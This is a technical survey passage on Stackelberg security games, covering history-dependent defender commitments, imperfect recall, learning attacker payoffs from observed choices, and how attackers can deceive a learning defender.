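A defender who already knows the attacker's strategy often doesn't need a record of past attacks. Suppose the guard at the two depots knows that a raider picks A on half of all nights and B on the rest, whatever has happened before. The average loss per night is 1 if A is left unguarded and 1/2 if B is, so the guard should stand at A every night, even after ten raids on B in a row.

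In *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games (Corrected Version)*, Vorobeychik and Singh (2012) prove the general result for stochastic games, which are Markov decision processes with two players. If one player commits to a stationary strategy, the other faces an ordinary Markov decision process and so has a best reply that depends only on the current state and needs no randomness.

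Memory helps the defender when the attacker's type is hidden, because the attacker's past moves are evidence about its type. Memory can also help when nothing is hidden if the defender commits first, because the defender can then promise to treat the attacker differently depending on what the attacker has done.

### Memory as evidence

In the barrier game, the same-action constraint makes the attacker's strategy stationary during the approach and again during the final run. A defender who knew the map could therefore ignore the route and look only at the cell where the approach ended. In *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games*, the defender's strategy depends on history only because the map is secret and the route gives information about it.

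Even so, the defender doesn't have to store the route. Once the map is fixed, the final run depends only on the starting cell and the barrier, so the defender needs only its belief about the map and the current cell. With two possible maps, that belief is a single number, which replaces a list of 4,096 possible histories.

*Stochastic Stackelberg games* (Vasal, 2020) extends this idea to games in which both sides have private types that change over time. Each side sees all past actions but only its own types. If each side has two possible types and two possible actions, a player could have seen more than 268 million different histories by the tenth step. Vasal replaces the record of actions with a pair of beliefs, one about each side's current type, and solves the game backward from the last step. The work then grows linearly with the number of steps instead of doubly exponentially, assuming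 a fixed number of possible beliefs. Beliefs actually form a continuum, which a computer has to approximate, and the equation at each step may have no solution.

Vasal also requires the defender's plan to be optimal after every history. This rules out any punishment that the defender would regret carrying out, so the method accounts for the value of evidence but not the full value of threats.

### Memory as a threat

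Vorobeychik and Singh show the value of threats with a short game that Vincent Conitzer suggested. The defender is the leader, but the attacker acts first, choosing whether to do damage. Damage costs the defender a large amount $M$ and earns the attacker a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, while restraint gives both sides nothing. In the next state, only the defender has a choice. It can fine the attacker $M$ or let it go, and neither option costs the defender anything. The game then ends.

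A stationary defender must act the same way in the second state whatever the attacker did in the first. The fine therefore doesn't depend on the attacker's conduct, so the attacker does the damage and collects $\varepsilon$. If the defender commits to fining the attacker only after damage, the attacker does no damage and the defender loses nothing. Since $M$ can be any size, the best stationary commitment can be arbitrarily worse than the best history-dependent one.

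This example overturned a published theorem. In the original version of *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, Vorobeychik and Singh reported a proof that stationary strategies are always enough. The corrected version labels that theorem false. The proof assumed that a single strategy is best for the leader from every state. It also worked backward from later states to earlier ones, which fails because the follower's early choices depend on what the leader has committed to do later.

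Whether a strategy counts as stationary depends on how the modeller defines the states. If the second state were split into "after damage" and "after restraint", a stationary defender could fine the attacker in one but not the other. Vorobeychik and Singh suggest a similar approach for patrols, in which a state can be a short sequence of the defender's recent moves. But the number of states multiplies with each additional move included in the sequence.

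Threats add nothing in an ordinary zero-sum game in which both sides see the state. Whatever hurts the attacker most is already best for the defender, so the defender has no separate punishment to threaten. *Convex-Concave Zero-Sum Markov Stackelberg Games* (Goktas, Prakash and Greenwald, 2024) describes a broad class of zero-sum games with a stationary equilibrium, including games in which the leader's move restricts the follower's options. The main conditions are that payoffs are bounded and that payoffs and options change continuously with the players' actions. Vorobeychik and Singh prove a similar result for teams, whose members share the same payoffs.

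Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019) prove by counterexample in *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games* that a stationary equilibrium may not exist outside these cases. Their exceptions include games with a myopic follower, which cares only about its immediate reward. A later fine can't deter such an attacker, so the defender gains nothing by making the fine depend on the past.

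A threat is also harder to make known than a patrol schedule, which an attacker can learn by watching. If a threat works perfectly, the defender never carries it out, so the attacker never sees it. The defender has to announce the threat or have punished someone before.

### Finding a commitment that uses memory

A record of past moves can also coordinate the two players, as an example in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (Aradhye, Bošanský and Hlaváček, 2021) shows. The follower can leave at the start with 5, and the leader then gets nothing. If the follower stays, the two outcomes that matter give the leader 3 and the follower 4, or the leader 1 and the follower 6. An even chance of each would give the leader 2 and the follower 5, just enough to make the follower stay. But the follower makes a late choice that determines which outcome it can reach. If the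 leader has no memory, the follower always heads for the outcome that gives it 6, and the leader gets 1.

A leader with memory begins with a random move that both players see and remember, which serves as a coin toss. Depending on the result, the leader will reduce the follower's payoff to zero unless the follower heads for the 4 in one case or the 6 in the other. By then the follower can no longer leave with 5, so it complies, and the leader averages 2.

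Their general method gives the players a shared set of memory states, most of which recommend a move to the follower. If the follower disobeys, the game permanently enters a "red flag" state, in which the leader plays to minimise the follower's payoff. For games without chance events that never return to an earlier position, Aradhye and colleagues prove that the number of memory states need only grow in proportion to the number of positions. A computer can find the best commitment in polynomial time. They extend the algorithm to games with loops by showing that some equilibrium visits each position at most twice.

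Memory makes this problem easier. When several paths lead to the same position, a leader without memory must act the same way there whichever path it took, so a good choice for one path may be bad for another. Earlier work showed that finding the best memoryless random commitment in these games is NP-hard. The same-action constraint causes a similar difficulty because the leader must make the same choice in several cells.

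*Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) uses this effect to prove that the problem is hard for stationary leaders. The proof starts from the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a logical formula. The game picks a clause at random and moves to a state for one of its variables, where the leader's action sets that variable to true or false. A stationary leader has to give each variable the same value whichever clause led there, so it gets the full payoff only if one assignment satisfies all the clauses. A leader who remembered the clause could set the same variable to true for one clause and false for another. To prevent this when the leader has a fixed amount of memory, the paper inserts enough idle states for the leader to forget the clause.

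The problem remains NP-hard with unlimited memory if the leader can't send signals, though the proof is different and relies on chance events. Aradhye and colleagues also find that chance events make their version NP-hard. Their fast algorithm therefore doesn't apply to a network intrusion in which each exploit succeeds only with some probability.

Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025), in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*, give a method for games that involve chance. Ordinary dynamic programming finds the best action in each state by working backward. That fails here because a change to the leader's later plan can alter what the follower does earlier. Their method replaces each state with a "credible set", which contains every probability distribution over states and histories that could have arisen from the leader's plan so far and some possible behaviour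 by the follower. The leader extends its plan one step at a time, and the method works out the follower's best reply only once the plan is complete. Dibangoye and colleagues prove that the optimal value of this enlarged problem equals that of the original game, and they approximate the solution by sampling credible sets, with a bound on the error.

The table gives some of their results for games of three or six steps. The leader's payoff comes first, followed by the computing time in seconds.

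| Game | Steps | Leader uses history | Leader uses current state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match, a game built to need punishment | 3 | 0 (0.01) | −1000 (0.01) |
| Match | 6 | 0 (0.03) | −2000 (0.03) |
| Centipede, in which players take or leave a growing pot | 6 | 4.67 (3.68) | 4.67 (0.11) |
| Patrolling | 6 | 0 (66.23) | 0 (4.0) |
| MABC, a cooperative game | 6 | 5.93 (208.6) | 5.93 (0.59) |

Dibangoye and colleagues describe both Match and Centipede as sensitive to history, but memory helped the leader only in Match. In Centipede, a leader that used only the current state did equally well at every length they tested. Patrolling is the closest of these games to the security problems in this field. There, a strategy with memory did no better and took about 16 times as long to compute. The theory predicts this lack of benefit, since Vorobeychik and Singh set up their patrolling game as zero-sum.

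A leader may later regret its commitment. *Stackelberg Stopping Games* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) gives an example in which the leader is a sponsor who can end a project and the follower is a developer who can walk away. If the developer expects the sponsor to stop halfway, it leaves at once. So the sponsor commits to funding the project to the end, and the developer stays. Halfway through, the sponsor would do better to stop, because its promise has already kept the developer from leaving at the start. The goal-coarse attacker in the barrier game faces a similar temptation at Point A.

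Zhang and Zhou recover a form of dynamic programming by adding one number to the state, the payoff that the leader's plan must still deliver to the follower. This number summarizes the leader's past promises, much as the belief summarizes past evidence, so the state does not need to include the whole history.

### Reversing the order in the barrier game

In the published barrier game, the attacker commits and the defender responds. The defender could instead announce a rule before the approach begins, such as "after the Up route, build barrier 1 with probability $x$". It would still build the barrier at the same point in the game, but the attacker would choose its route knowing the rule. *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* does not include the following calculation, which uses the published payoffs and only the two reported routes. The calculation assumes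 that the two maps are equally likely, that start-coarse attackers always go Up, and that the defender always builds barrier 1 after the Right route.

In the published solution, the defender chooses each barrier half the time after Up. Announcing this rule would be a mistake, because every goal-coarse attacker would then go Up. Goal-coarse attackers would average −0.354 in the final run and start-coarse attackers −0.065, which would raise the attacker's average over both types from −0.311 to −0.209.

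To prevent this, the defender has to build barrier 1 more often after Up. A goal-coarse attacker that goes Up gets

$$-0.800\,x + 0.093\,(1-x) = 0.093 - 0.893\,x.$$

This equals the −0.670 from the Right route when $x = 0.763/0.893 \approx 0.854$. The goal-coarse attacker then has no reason to prefer Up. A start-coarse attacker gets $0.095 \times 0.854 - 0.225 \times 0.146 \approx 0.048$, so the average is again −0.311. Building barrier 1 even more often would only help the start-coarse attackers, since the goal-coarse ones would already be going Right.

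If the defender uses a probability of 0.854, it makes no difference on these two routes who commits first. If the attacker has already committed to the published strategy, the defender does equally well with either barrier. If the defender commits first, only 0.854 gives it the best result. This probability also protects the defender if the goal-coarse attacker breaks its commitment at Point A, because the attacker no longer gains by going Up.

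The order of commitment changes what the defender needs to know. The attacker's best mixture of routes depends on how common each map is, but the defender's 0.854 is the same for any prior probability of the goal-coarse map above 0.264. So a defender unsure of the exact prior could still announce the right rule.

Which side commits first also changes which attackers benefit from secrecy. Both types benefit under the published 50–50 reply, but under the 0.854 rule the goal-coarse attacker gains nothing and the start-coarse attacker gains 0.273 in the final run.

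Other routes could change these figures. With barrier 1 in place, a start-coarse attacker would get 0.109 from the end of the Right route, more than the 0.048 it gets after Up. The calculation assumes the obstacles make the journey there not worth making, as Guan, Maity and Tsiotras report for their grid.

### Two junctions and one probability

Who commits first no longer matters in that calculation because the goal-coarse attacker makes a single random choice at Point A, so its average payoff is linear in the probability it uses. The payoff can stop being linear when the same-action constraint makes an attacker use the same probability more than once.

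Suppose an attacker passes two junctions that belong to the same superstate, so it must go Left with the same probability $p$ at each. The defender places one of two barriers, A or B. The attacker wins by going Right twice if the barrier is A or Left twice if it is B, and loses on any other route. It can't see the barrier until it has passed both junctions.

If the attacker commits to $p$ first, the defender picks the barrier that gives it the smaller chance of winning. The attacker's best result is

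$$\max_p \min\{p^2,\ (1-p)^2\} = \tfrac14,$$

at $p = 1/2$. Half the time an attacker using this strategy goes Left once and Right once, and loses whichever barrier stands.

Now suppose the defender commits first and places B with probability $q$. The attacker's chance of winning is

$$q\,p^2 + (1-q)(1-p)^2.$$

This curve bends upward as a function of $p$, so its highest point is at one end. The attacker should therefore always go Left or always go Right, and it wins with probability $q$ or $1-q$, whichever is larger. The defender's best choice is $q = 1/2$, which limits the attacker to winning half the time.

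The attacker therefore halves its chance of success, from 1/2 to 1/4, by committing first, even though the game is zero-sum. The usual result that commitment does no harm requires an equilibrium when both sides choose at once, and this game has none. Whether the defender favours one barrier or gives both equal chances, the attacker does best by going the same way at both junctions, and the defender then wants to change its choice.

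An attacker with a little memory could avoid the problem by tossing one coin before setting out, then going Left twice on heads and Right twice on tails. It would win half the time whichever barrier stood, even if it had to commit first. But the same-action constraint doesn't allow the attacker to remember the result at the second junction, so it has to make a new, independent draw there.

### What research on imperfect recall adds

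Game theorists call this imperfect recall. In the standard definition, given in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024), a player has perfect recall if any two positions that it can't tell apart follow the same sequence of its own earlier observations and actions. Drawing a whole plan at the start is equivalent to randomising afresh at each decision if the player has perfect recall, but may not be without it. The coin-tossing attacker uses a *mixed* strategy, which randomises over whole plans, while the attacker with one shared $p$ uses a *behavioural* strategy, which randomises separately at each decision.

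*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a game closely related to the two junctions, called the forgetful penalty shoot-out. A footballer chooses a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice. The goalkeeper guesses a side, and the shot can succeed only if the kicker's two choices match. The game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies but none in behavioural strategies.

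The footballer may use a different probability for each choice, while the attacker must use the same one at both junctions. Letting the attacker vary its probabilities wouldn't help it. If it went Left with probability $p_1$ at the first junction and $p_2$ at the second, the smaller of $p_1p_2$ and $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ would still be at most 1/4. The attacker does worse because it forgets its first draw, and having to use equal probabilities does it no further harm.

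The shared probability does matter when an attacker has to do different things in places it treats alike. A player that can't tell whether it has already faced the same decision is absentminded, which is an extreme form of imperfect recall. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who has to continue at two identical junctions and exit at the third. If the driver continues with probability $c$ each time, the expected payoff is $6c^2(1-c)$. Always continuing or always exiting earns nothing, while $c = 2/3$ earns about 0.89. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) notes more generally that an absentminded player may have to randomise to respond as well as possible, while a definite plan is enough for any other player. This is why the goal-coarse attacker has to wander at random even after it has seen the barrier.

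Imperfect recall also makes equilibria hard to find. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) notes that even a zero-sum game may have no equilibrium in behavioural strategies, and that checking for one is NP-hard. Tewolde and colleagues show that the approximate version of this question belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder still. The question remains that hard even when the game is zero-sum and one player remembers everything, as in a contest between a forgetful attacker and a defender with a full record.

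Some recent algorithms avoid part of the difficulty by assuming that players always know how many moves have been made. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) makes this assumption and points out that it excludes absentmindedness, because a player who can count moves can tell a first visit from a second. The attacker in the barrier game must use the same probabilities in a superstate however many moves it has made, so these algorithms don't directly apply.

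An attacker may be designed to forget. Tewolde and colleagues note that the first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em discarded unimportant details of past play to represent the present in more detail. A team whose members can't communicate is in the same position as one forgetful player. Two raiders who reach separate junctions without radios can't match their choices by randomising on the spot, but they can agree on a direction before they leave.

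## Learning an attacker's payoffs from its choices, and being deceived

Suppose the guard at the two depots doesn't know what the raider would gain at either one, only that a failed raid is worth nothing. The defender can still choose the probability $p$ of guarding A, give the raider time to observe it, and see which depot the raider picks. At $p = 1/2$ the raider goes to A. At 3/4 it goes to B, at 5/8 to A and at 11/16 to B. After each response the defender halves the interval that must contain the switching point, and the interval closes in on 2/3. At that point both depots are worth the same to the raider, so if the raider values them at $v_A$ and $v_B$,

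$$v_A(1-p) = v_B\,p, \qquad \frac{v_A}{v_B} = \frac{p}{1-p} = 2.$$

The defender now knows that A is worth twice as much as B to the raider. It can find its best commitment without knowing either amount.

### Searching the best-response regions

A target's best-response region is the set of commitments that lead the attacker to choose that target. At the depots, the regions are two stretches of a line that meet at 2/3. With $n$ targets, a commitment is a list of $n$ coverage probabilities, and each region is a convex solid with flat faces. A defender who knew the attacker's payoffs could find the best commitment with linear programs. A defender who doesn't know them can't write down the faces, but can test whether a commitment lies in a region by trying it and seeing which target the attacker chooses.

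Blum and colleagues build their algorithm on this test. An existing optimisation method can find the best point in a convex region from yes-or-no tests alone, if it starts well inside the region. Finding the regions is harder, since some may be tiny. The algorithm begins with one region and looks for the best commitment as if the attacker could choose only targets whose regions the algorithm has already found. If the attacker responds by choosing another target, that commitment provides a starting point in a new region and the search restarts. Blum and colleagues prove that if the attacker keeps to the known targets, the best commitment overall lies in a known region, so the defender can stop exploring.

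To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best payoff with probability $1-\delta$, the defender needs a number of trials of order

$$n^{6.5}\left(\log\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta} + L\right),$$

where $L$ measures how many bits it takes to write down the payoffs. The previous algorithm's bound grew with the number of pure strategies, which can be exponential in the number of targets. The new guarantee requires every region that exists to contain a ball of radius $1/2^L$. Some condition of this kind is necessary. If the attacker chose the only harmless target under just one exact set of probabilities, no search could be relied on to find it.

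In *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019) reduce the bound to order $n^3L$. For each target, they keep an inner and an outer estimate of its region and test the corners of the outer estimate. With ten targets, the new bound is about 3,000 times smaller. They also prove that in general Stackelberg games the number of trials can grow exponentially with the number of actions, because an undiscovered region may lie in any corner.

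Every trial is a real attack, so even a polynomial number may be too many. One reviewer of the 2014 paper asked how often such games occur and whether attackers' payoffs stay constant for long enough. Blum and colleagues replied that they had routine work in mind, such as catching smugglers, where a single loss is small. They said that although individual smugglers change, the type of smuggler and the site they try to get through stay the same.

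### Attackers who change from round to round

If several types of smuggler use the same route, the defender may see what each smuggler does without knowing the smuggler's type. Researchers measure a defender's learning in this setting by its regret, the total payoff it loses over $T$ rounds compared with using the best commitment throughout. If regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

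In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026), the defender doesn't know the attacker types' payoffs or how common each type is. If the defender sees only the attacker's actions, its regret can be exponential in $L$, the number of bits that describe the payoffs, even with a small, fixed number of actions and types. For 32-bit payoffs, the lower bound is of order $2^{64}$. In the proof, the useful commitments lie in one small region, which could be in any of about $2^{2L}$ places. Every commitment outside that region produces the same observations, so a wrong guess doesn't help the defender decide where to look next, unlike a trial at the depots.

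If the defender also learns each attacker's type after the round, Bollini and colleagues achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. In each epoch, their algorithm estimates how common the types are, sets aside those too rare to matter yet, and maps the best-response regions of the others. It then discards commitments that fall too far short of the best and halves the permitted shortfall for the next epoch. The regret still grows exponentially with the number of the defender's actions, and Peng and colleagues showed that this is unavoidable even with a single type.

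Seeing only actions is much less of a handicap when the defender knows what each type wants. Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, assume that the defender knows this and is missing only the frequencies of the types. The defender can then compute all the best-response regions in advance, and regret again grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. In the depot example, suppose each night brings a new raider, either blind to B or sighted. If the guard always stands at A, blind raiders go to A and sighted ones go to B, so the defender can estimate the share of sighted raiders from the share of raids on B.

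The number of targets an attacker can hit may change too, as when a botnet takes over more machines or poachers set more snares in one season than another. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one hits vary arbitrarily between rounds. The defender knows the payoffs but may see only the aggregate result of each round. Chen and colleagues express the payoff of every candidate strategy in terms of a small set of basis strategies, so that one aggregate result helps to estimate all of them. Regret then grows at a rate of order $\sqrt{T}$, which they prove is the best possible, whereas some earlier methods for learning from partial information had regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, regret would be 1,000 at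 the new rate and 10,000 at the earlier one.

### What noisy choices reveal

An attacker that always makes its best choice shows which target it prefers but not by how much. A noisy attacker shows both. Under quantal response, the frequencies of any two choices $j$ and $k$ satisfy

$$\ln\frac{P(j)}{P(k)} = \lambda\,\bigl(u(j)-u(k)\bigr),$$

so a defender who knows the precision $\lambda$ can read the difference in value from the frequencies. Take a raider with $\lambda = 1$. If the guard always stands at A, the raider chooses B about 73% of the time, which implies that B is worth 1 more than a failed raid. If the guard always stands at B, the raider chooses A about 88% of the time, which implies a difference of 2. Two fixed positions have revealed both payoffs, with no search for a boundary.

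Inferring a game's payoffs from the players' behaviour is called inverse game theory. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, prove that this approach works in general. If the leader has $m$ actions and can observe the follower's exact frequencies, $m$ suitably different commitments are enough to recover every payoff difference that affects behaviour, however many actions the follower has. If the leader sees only one choice at a time, the number of observations it needs is of order

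$$\frac{m\log(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of follower actions, $\epsilon$ is the permitted error scaled by $\lambda$, and $\rho$ is the smallest probability with which the follower takes any action during the trials. With an exactly rational follower, the number can be exponential.

The extra information matters because a noisy attacker sometimes takes options that a rational one never would. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the follower gets 1 from one action and 0.9 from the other, whatever the leader does. Against a perfectly rational follower, the leader should choose the move that gives it 1.1 over the one that gives it 0.9. But if the follower takes its worse action, the first move gives the leader −99 and the second gives it 100. At $\lambda = 7.6$, a value estimated from experiments with people, the follower takes its worse action about 32% of the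 time, so the leader's average payoff is about −31 from the first move and about 32 from the second.

Noise in the raider's choices helps the defender learn its payoffs only if there is enough of it. With the depots' values rescaled to 1 for A and 1/2 for B, and $\lambda = 8$, the raider goes to B about once in 3,000 nights if the guard is always there, so measuring that frequency would take many thousands of raids. When a commitment nearly always produces the same response, Wu and colleagues therefore mix a random strategy into it. This helped in their simulations, but less as the follower came closer to perfect rationality. All their tests used randomly generated games, since they could not obtain the security data on real choices, and one set of tests allowed ten million observations per game.

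They also take $\lambda$ as given. A defender who assumes the wrong value will misjudge the size of the payoffs but still predict this attacker's choices correctly. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) applies the same model of noisy choice to games where both sides choose from a continuous range of actions.

### A raider that poses as blind

All these methods assume that the attacker's choices, noisy or not, reflect what it wants. But the sighted raider at the depots has a reason to mislead the guard. It loses nothing by posing as blind while the guard covers A two times in three, and once the guard settles at A, the raider can switch to B and earn 1 a night instead of 2/3.

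How long this lasts depends on whether the defender keeps learning. If it learns for a fixed period and then keeps to one plan, the raider earns the extra 1/3 every night until the plan changes. If it keeps updating its belief, the first raid on B rules out the blind type and the guard returns to the 2/3 mixture, so the raider gains a total of 1/3 from the deception.

The defender can also make pretending less worthwhile by choosing a different coverage while it learns. If the guard stands at A 80% of the time, the raider gives up 0.4 each night it pretends. After $k$ such nights and $N$ nights under a fixed plan, the raider has gained from pretending only if $N/3 > 0.4k$. Ten nights of testing would therefore deter it from pretending if the plan lasted no more than 12 nights. The drawback of testing is that a truthful sighted raider earns 0.8 a night during the test instead of 2/3.

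### Why lying leads to the maximin strategy

Some attackers can gain by imitating another type of attacker both while the defender learns and afterwards. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies this strategy. Its example has one guard and two targets, A and B. The attacker values A at 3 and B at 1, but the defender loses 1 if either is successfully attacked, so the game is not zero-sum.

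Against a truthful attacker, the defender learns to cover A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. The attacker then expects to gain 3/4 from either target and, by the usual tie-breaking assumption, chooses A, where the defender expects to lose only 1/4. If the attacker instead behaves throughout as if A were worth just 1, the defender learns to cover each target half the time. The attacker again chooses A, which is consistent with its pretence, but it now expects to gain 3/2 and the defender expects to lose 1/2.

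Equal coverage is the defender's maximin strategy, and Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker can do no better than to make the defender play that strategy. Whatever type the attacker imitates, the defender ends up with a commitment that it expects to be at least as good as its maximin strategy, since it could always have chosen that strategy instead. The target that the attacker hits must therefore have at least enough coverage to give the defender its maximin payoff there. The best the attacker can hope for is to find every target at this minimum and hit the one it truly likes best, which the maximin strategy allows. To make the defender play that strategy, the attacker can pose as a type whose gains are exactly the defender's losses. Such a type would normally be indifferent between all the targets under the maximin strategy, so the attacker can hit its favourite and still act as that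 type would.

The defender could have computed its maximin strategy without observing any attacks, so it gains nothing from learning if the attacker's lie succeeds. The proof gives one optimal lie that has this effect in any game of this kind. If the maximin strategy leaves no target completely unguarded or completely guarded, every optimal lie has this effect.

The sighted raider at the depots can't profit from a lie of this kind. Its gains are already the defender's losses, so telling the truth leads the defender to play its maximin strategy, and continuing to pretend to be blind would mean raiding a guarded depot for no gain. The raider can gain only by changing its behaviour after the defender has stopped learning. Gan and colleagues exclude such a switch, arguing that it would alert the defender.

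An attacker may not need to know the defender's payoffs to find the best way to misrepresent its own. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) shows that in general Stackelberg games, the follower (here, the attacker) can find the best misrepresentation from a polynomial number of exchanges with the leader (the defender), whereas the leader may need exponentially many to learn how the follower responds. The proof assumes that the follower can present different payoffs and see which equilibrium results from each.

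### Committing to a policy

The lie works because the defender always plays the commitment that looks best against the type it has learned. In the example, it could cover B slightly less:

| | Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Target chosen | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Truthful attacker** | 0.75 | 0.25 | A | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| **Lie, usual response** | 0.50 | 0.50 | A | 1.50 | −0.50 |
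| **Lie, adjusted response** | 0.50 | 0.49 | B | 0.51 | −0.51 |

An attacker that claims to value both targets equally must now choose B to act consistently with that claim. It gets 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would get by telling the truth.

Gan and colleagues turn this adjustment into a general remedy. The defender commits in advance to a policy that assigns a coverage and an expected target to every attacker type it might learn. The attacker knows the policy and chooses which type to imitate. This is again a Stackelberg game, but the defender now commits to how it will use what it learns.

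Policies are hard to compare by their worst result, because no policy can beat the maximin payoff against a truly zero-sum attacker. Gan and colleagues instead shift all payoffs so that none is negative, then divide the defender's payoff against each attacker type by what it would have got if that type had been truthful. The policy's efficiency is the lowest of these ratios. An efficiency of 1 means that the defender loses nothing when attackers lie.

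Their algorithm first picks an efficiency $\xi$ to aim for. It ranks the possible attacker types by how well the defender would do against them, best first, and works down the list. For each type, it calculates the lowest coverage of every target that gives the defender at least $\xi$ times its truthful payoff if that target is attacked, and that leaves no type higher on the list with anything to gain by imitating this one. The type is expected to attack the target it would like best at these levels. The algorithm then lowers the type's usual optimal coverage wherever it exceeds these levels. If the finished policy reaches $\xi$, the algorithm tries a higher value, and otherwise a lower one. Under the resulting policy, every type does best by telling the truth. The running time is polynomial in the number of targets, guards and types, whereas the same problem is NP-hard in general Stackelberg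 games.

If the two types in the example are the only possible ones, the policy reaches an efficiency of 1. The defender keeps both of its usual commitments and only steers the attacker towards B when coverage is equal. This does not hurt the defender against an attacker that really values the targets equally, because the defender loses 1/2 at either target.

When there are too many types to list, Gan and colleagues suggest a simpler policy. The defender plays the usual commitment for the type it has learned but randomises which of the tied targets it steers the attacker towards, favouring those where it would lose less. In the example, the defender would lose the same at both targets, so it would steer the liar to each half the time. The liar would then average 1, which is less than 1.5 but more than the 0.75 it would get by telling the truth, so the policy reduces the incentive to lie but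 doesn't remove it.

In simulations with 100 randomly generated types, the defender lost very little by ignoring manipulation. Adding a zero-sum type to each set gave the other types something worth imitating, and the efficiency of the usual approach fell sharply. The optimal policy stayed far more efficient, sometimes close to 1, and the simpler policy was generally between the two. Manipulation is therefore most dangerous to a defender when a purely hostile attacker is plausible, as it usually is in security.

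### When a patient attacker stops pretending

An attacker can benefit from deceiving the defender only if more rounds follow. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, compute equilibria for games of two and three rounds in which both sides move simultaneously, the defender updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and the attacker takes that updating into account. In the last round, the attacker chooses the action with the best immediate payoff.

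Before that, attackers lied most often when the defender was unsure of their type, since one misleading attack does little to sway a defender who is nearly certain. They also lied more when there were more targets, and less as the number of guards approached the number of targets. In three-round games, attackers were somewhat more likely to lie in the first round than in two-round games, since they had longer to benefit. Those that were truthful in the first round sometimes began to lie in the second, mainly when the defender thought their true type unlikely.

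Nguyen and colleagues also tested a defender who used Bayes' rule but assumed that the attacker never looked ahead. This defender lost heavily to a deceptive attacker, while a defender who allowed for deception avoided most of that loss. However, the calculation is slow. With three rounds and five targets, it took more than 24 minutes.

Deception may disappear in some games where the attacker sees the defender's commitment before each attack. With two targets, two attacker types and one guard, Nguyen and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium in which the attacker always makes its best immediate choice. The proof requires that the defender doesn't randomise over commitments and that failed attacks hurt the attacker. It doesn't cover the depots, which have the same numbers of targets, types and guards, because a failed raid there merely earns nothing. The blind pose also relied on the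 defender wrongly assuming how a sighted raider would behave, which can't happen in equilibrium.

A defender can also discourage deception by waiting before it acts on the attacker's responses. If the attacker values later gains less than immediate ones, the delay reduces its reward for misleading the defender. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) describes the resulting trade-off. An algorithm that acts quickly on each response learns more efficiently, but it must tolerate more responses that are not the attacker's best.

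### One deceiver among many attackers

Rangers who find snares often can't tell who set them, so they may fit one behavioural model to a population of poachers. A single attacker can then mislead them by adding enough unusual attacks to shift the fitted model, without having to imitate anyone consistently.

Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, consider a defender who knows the attackers' payoffs and estimates only their common precision $\lambda$. One perfectly rational attacker distorts the data, then attacks its best target once the defender has chosen a strategy. Butler and colleagues prove that this attacker's best distortion never produces a lower estimate when the others' true precision is higher. The defender can therefore work backward from its estimate to an interval of true values that could have produced it. It does this by trying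 a value, solving the deceiver's problem for it, and moving up or down according to the result. The defender then chooses the strategy that does best against the worst precision in the interval, allowing for the rational attacker's final choice.

In simulations of more than 200 games per setting, the payoff of a defender who ignored the deception fell steeply as the deceiver's share of the attacks grew. With the correction, the payoff fell much more gradually. The deceiver also did worse as its share grew, because the corrected defender knew the share and planned more of its defence around a fully rational opponent. A real defender would have to estimate the share. The method also assumes that the deceiver expects a naive defender, so an attacker that anticipated the correction could choose a different distortion.

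## Attackers that follow a learning algorithm

The raider that found depot A unguarded on its first night and kept repeating what worked follows an update rule, a procedure that uses the results of past raids to choose the next one. It has no fixed strategy to infer, but a defender who knows the rule can predict the next raid. The defender can also influence later raids, because the raider will learn from tonight's guard position.

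Suppose the raider learns each morning what each depot would have yielded, and keeps a running total for each. After ten nights with the guard at A, the totals are 0 for A and 10 for B. If the guard then moves to B, A's total grows by 2 a night and equals B's after five nights. A raider that chooses the depot with the higher total will keep attacking B for about five nights, whereas one that looks only at the previous night will switch to A after one. The length of the delay helps the defender tell which rule the raider is using.

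### Regret and the common learning rules

Much of this theory comes from economics. In 2018 Mark Braverman and colleagues showed that a seller who knows how a buyer learns can take almost all the buyer's gains from trade. The theory judges a learner by its regret, which here belongs to the attacker. External regret is the gap between what the attacker earned and what its best single action would have earned against the same moves by the defender:

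$$\max_b \sum_{t=1}^T u(a_t,b) - \sum_{t=1}^T u(a_t,b_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the defender's action in round $t$, $b_t$ is the attacker's, and $u$ is the attacker's payoff. A no-regret learner is an agent whose average shortfall against its best fixed action in hindsight goes to zero.

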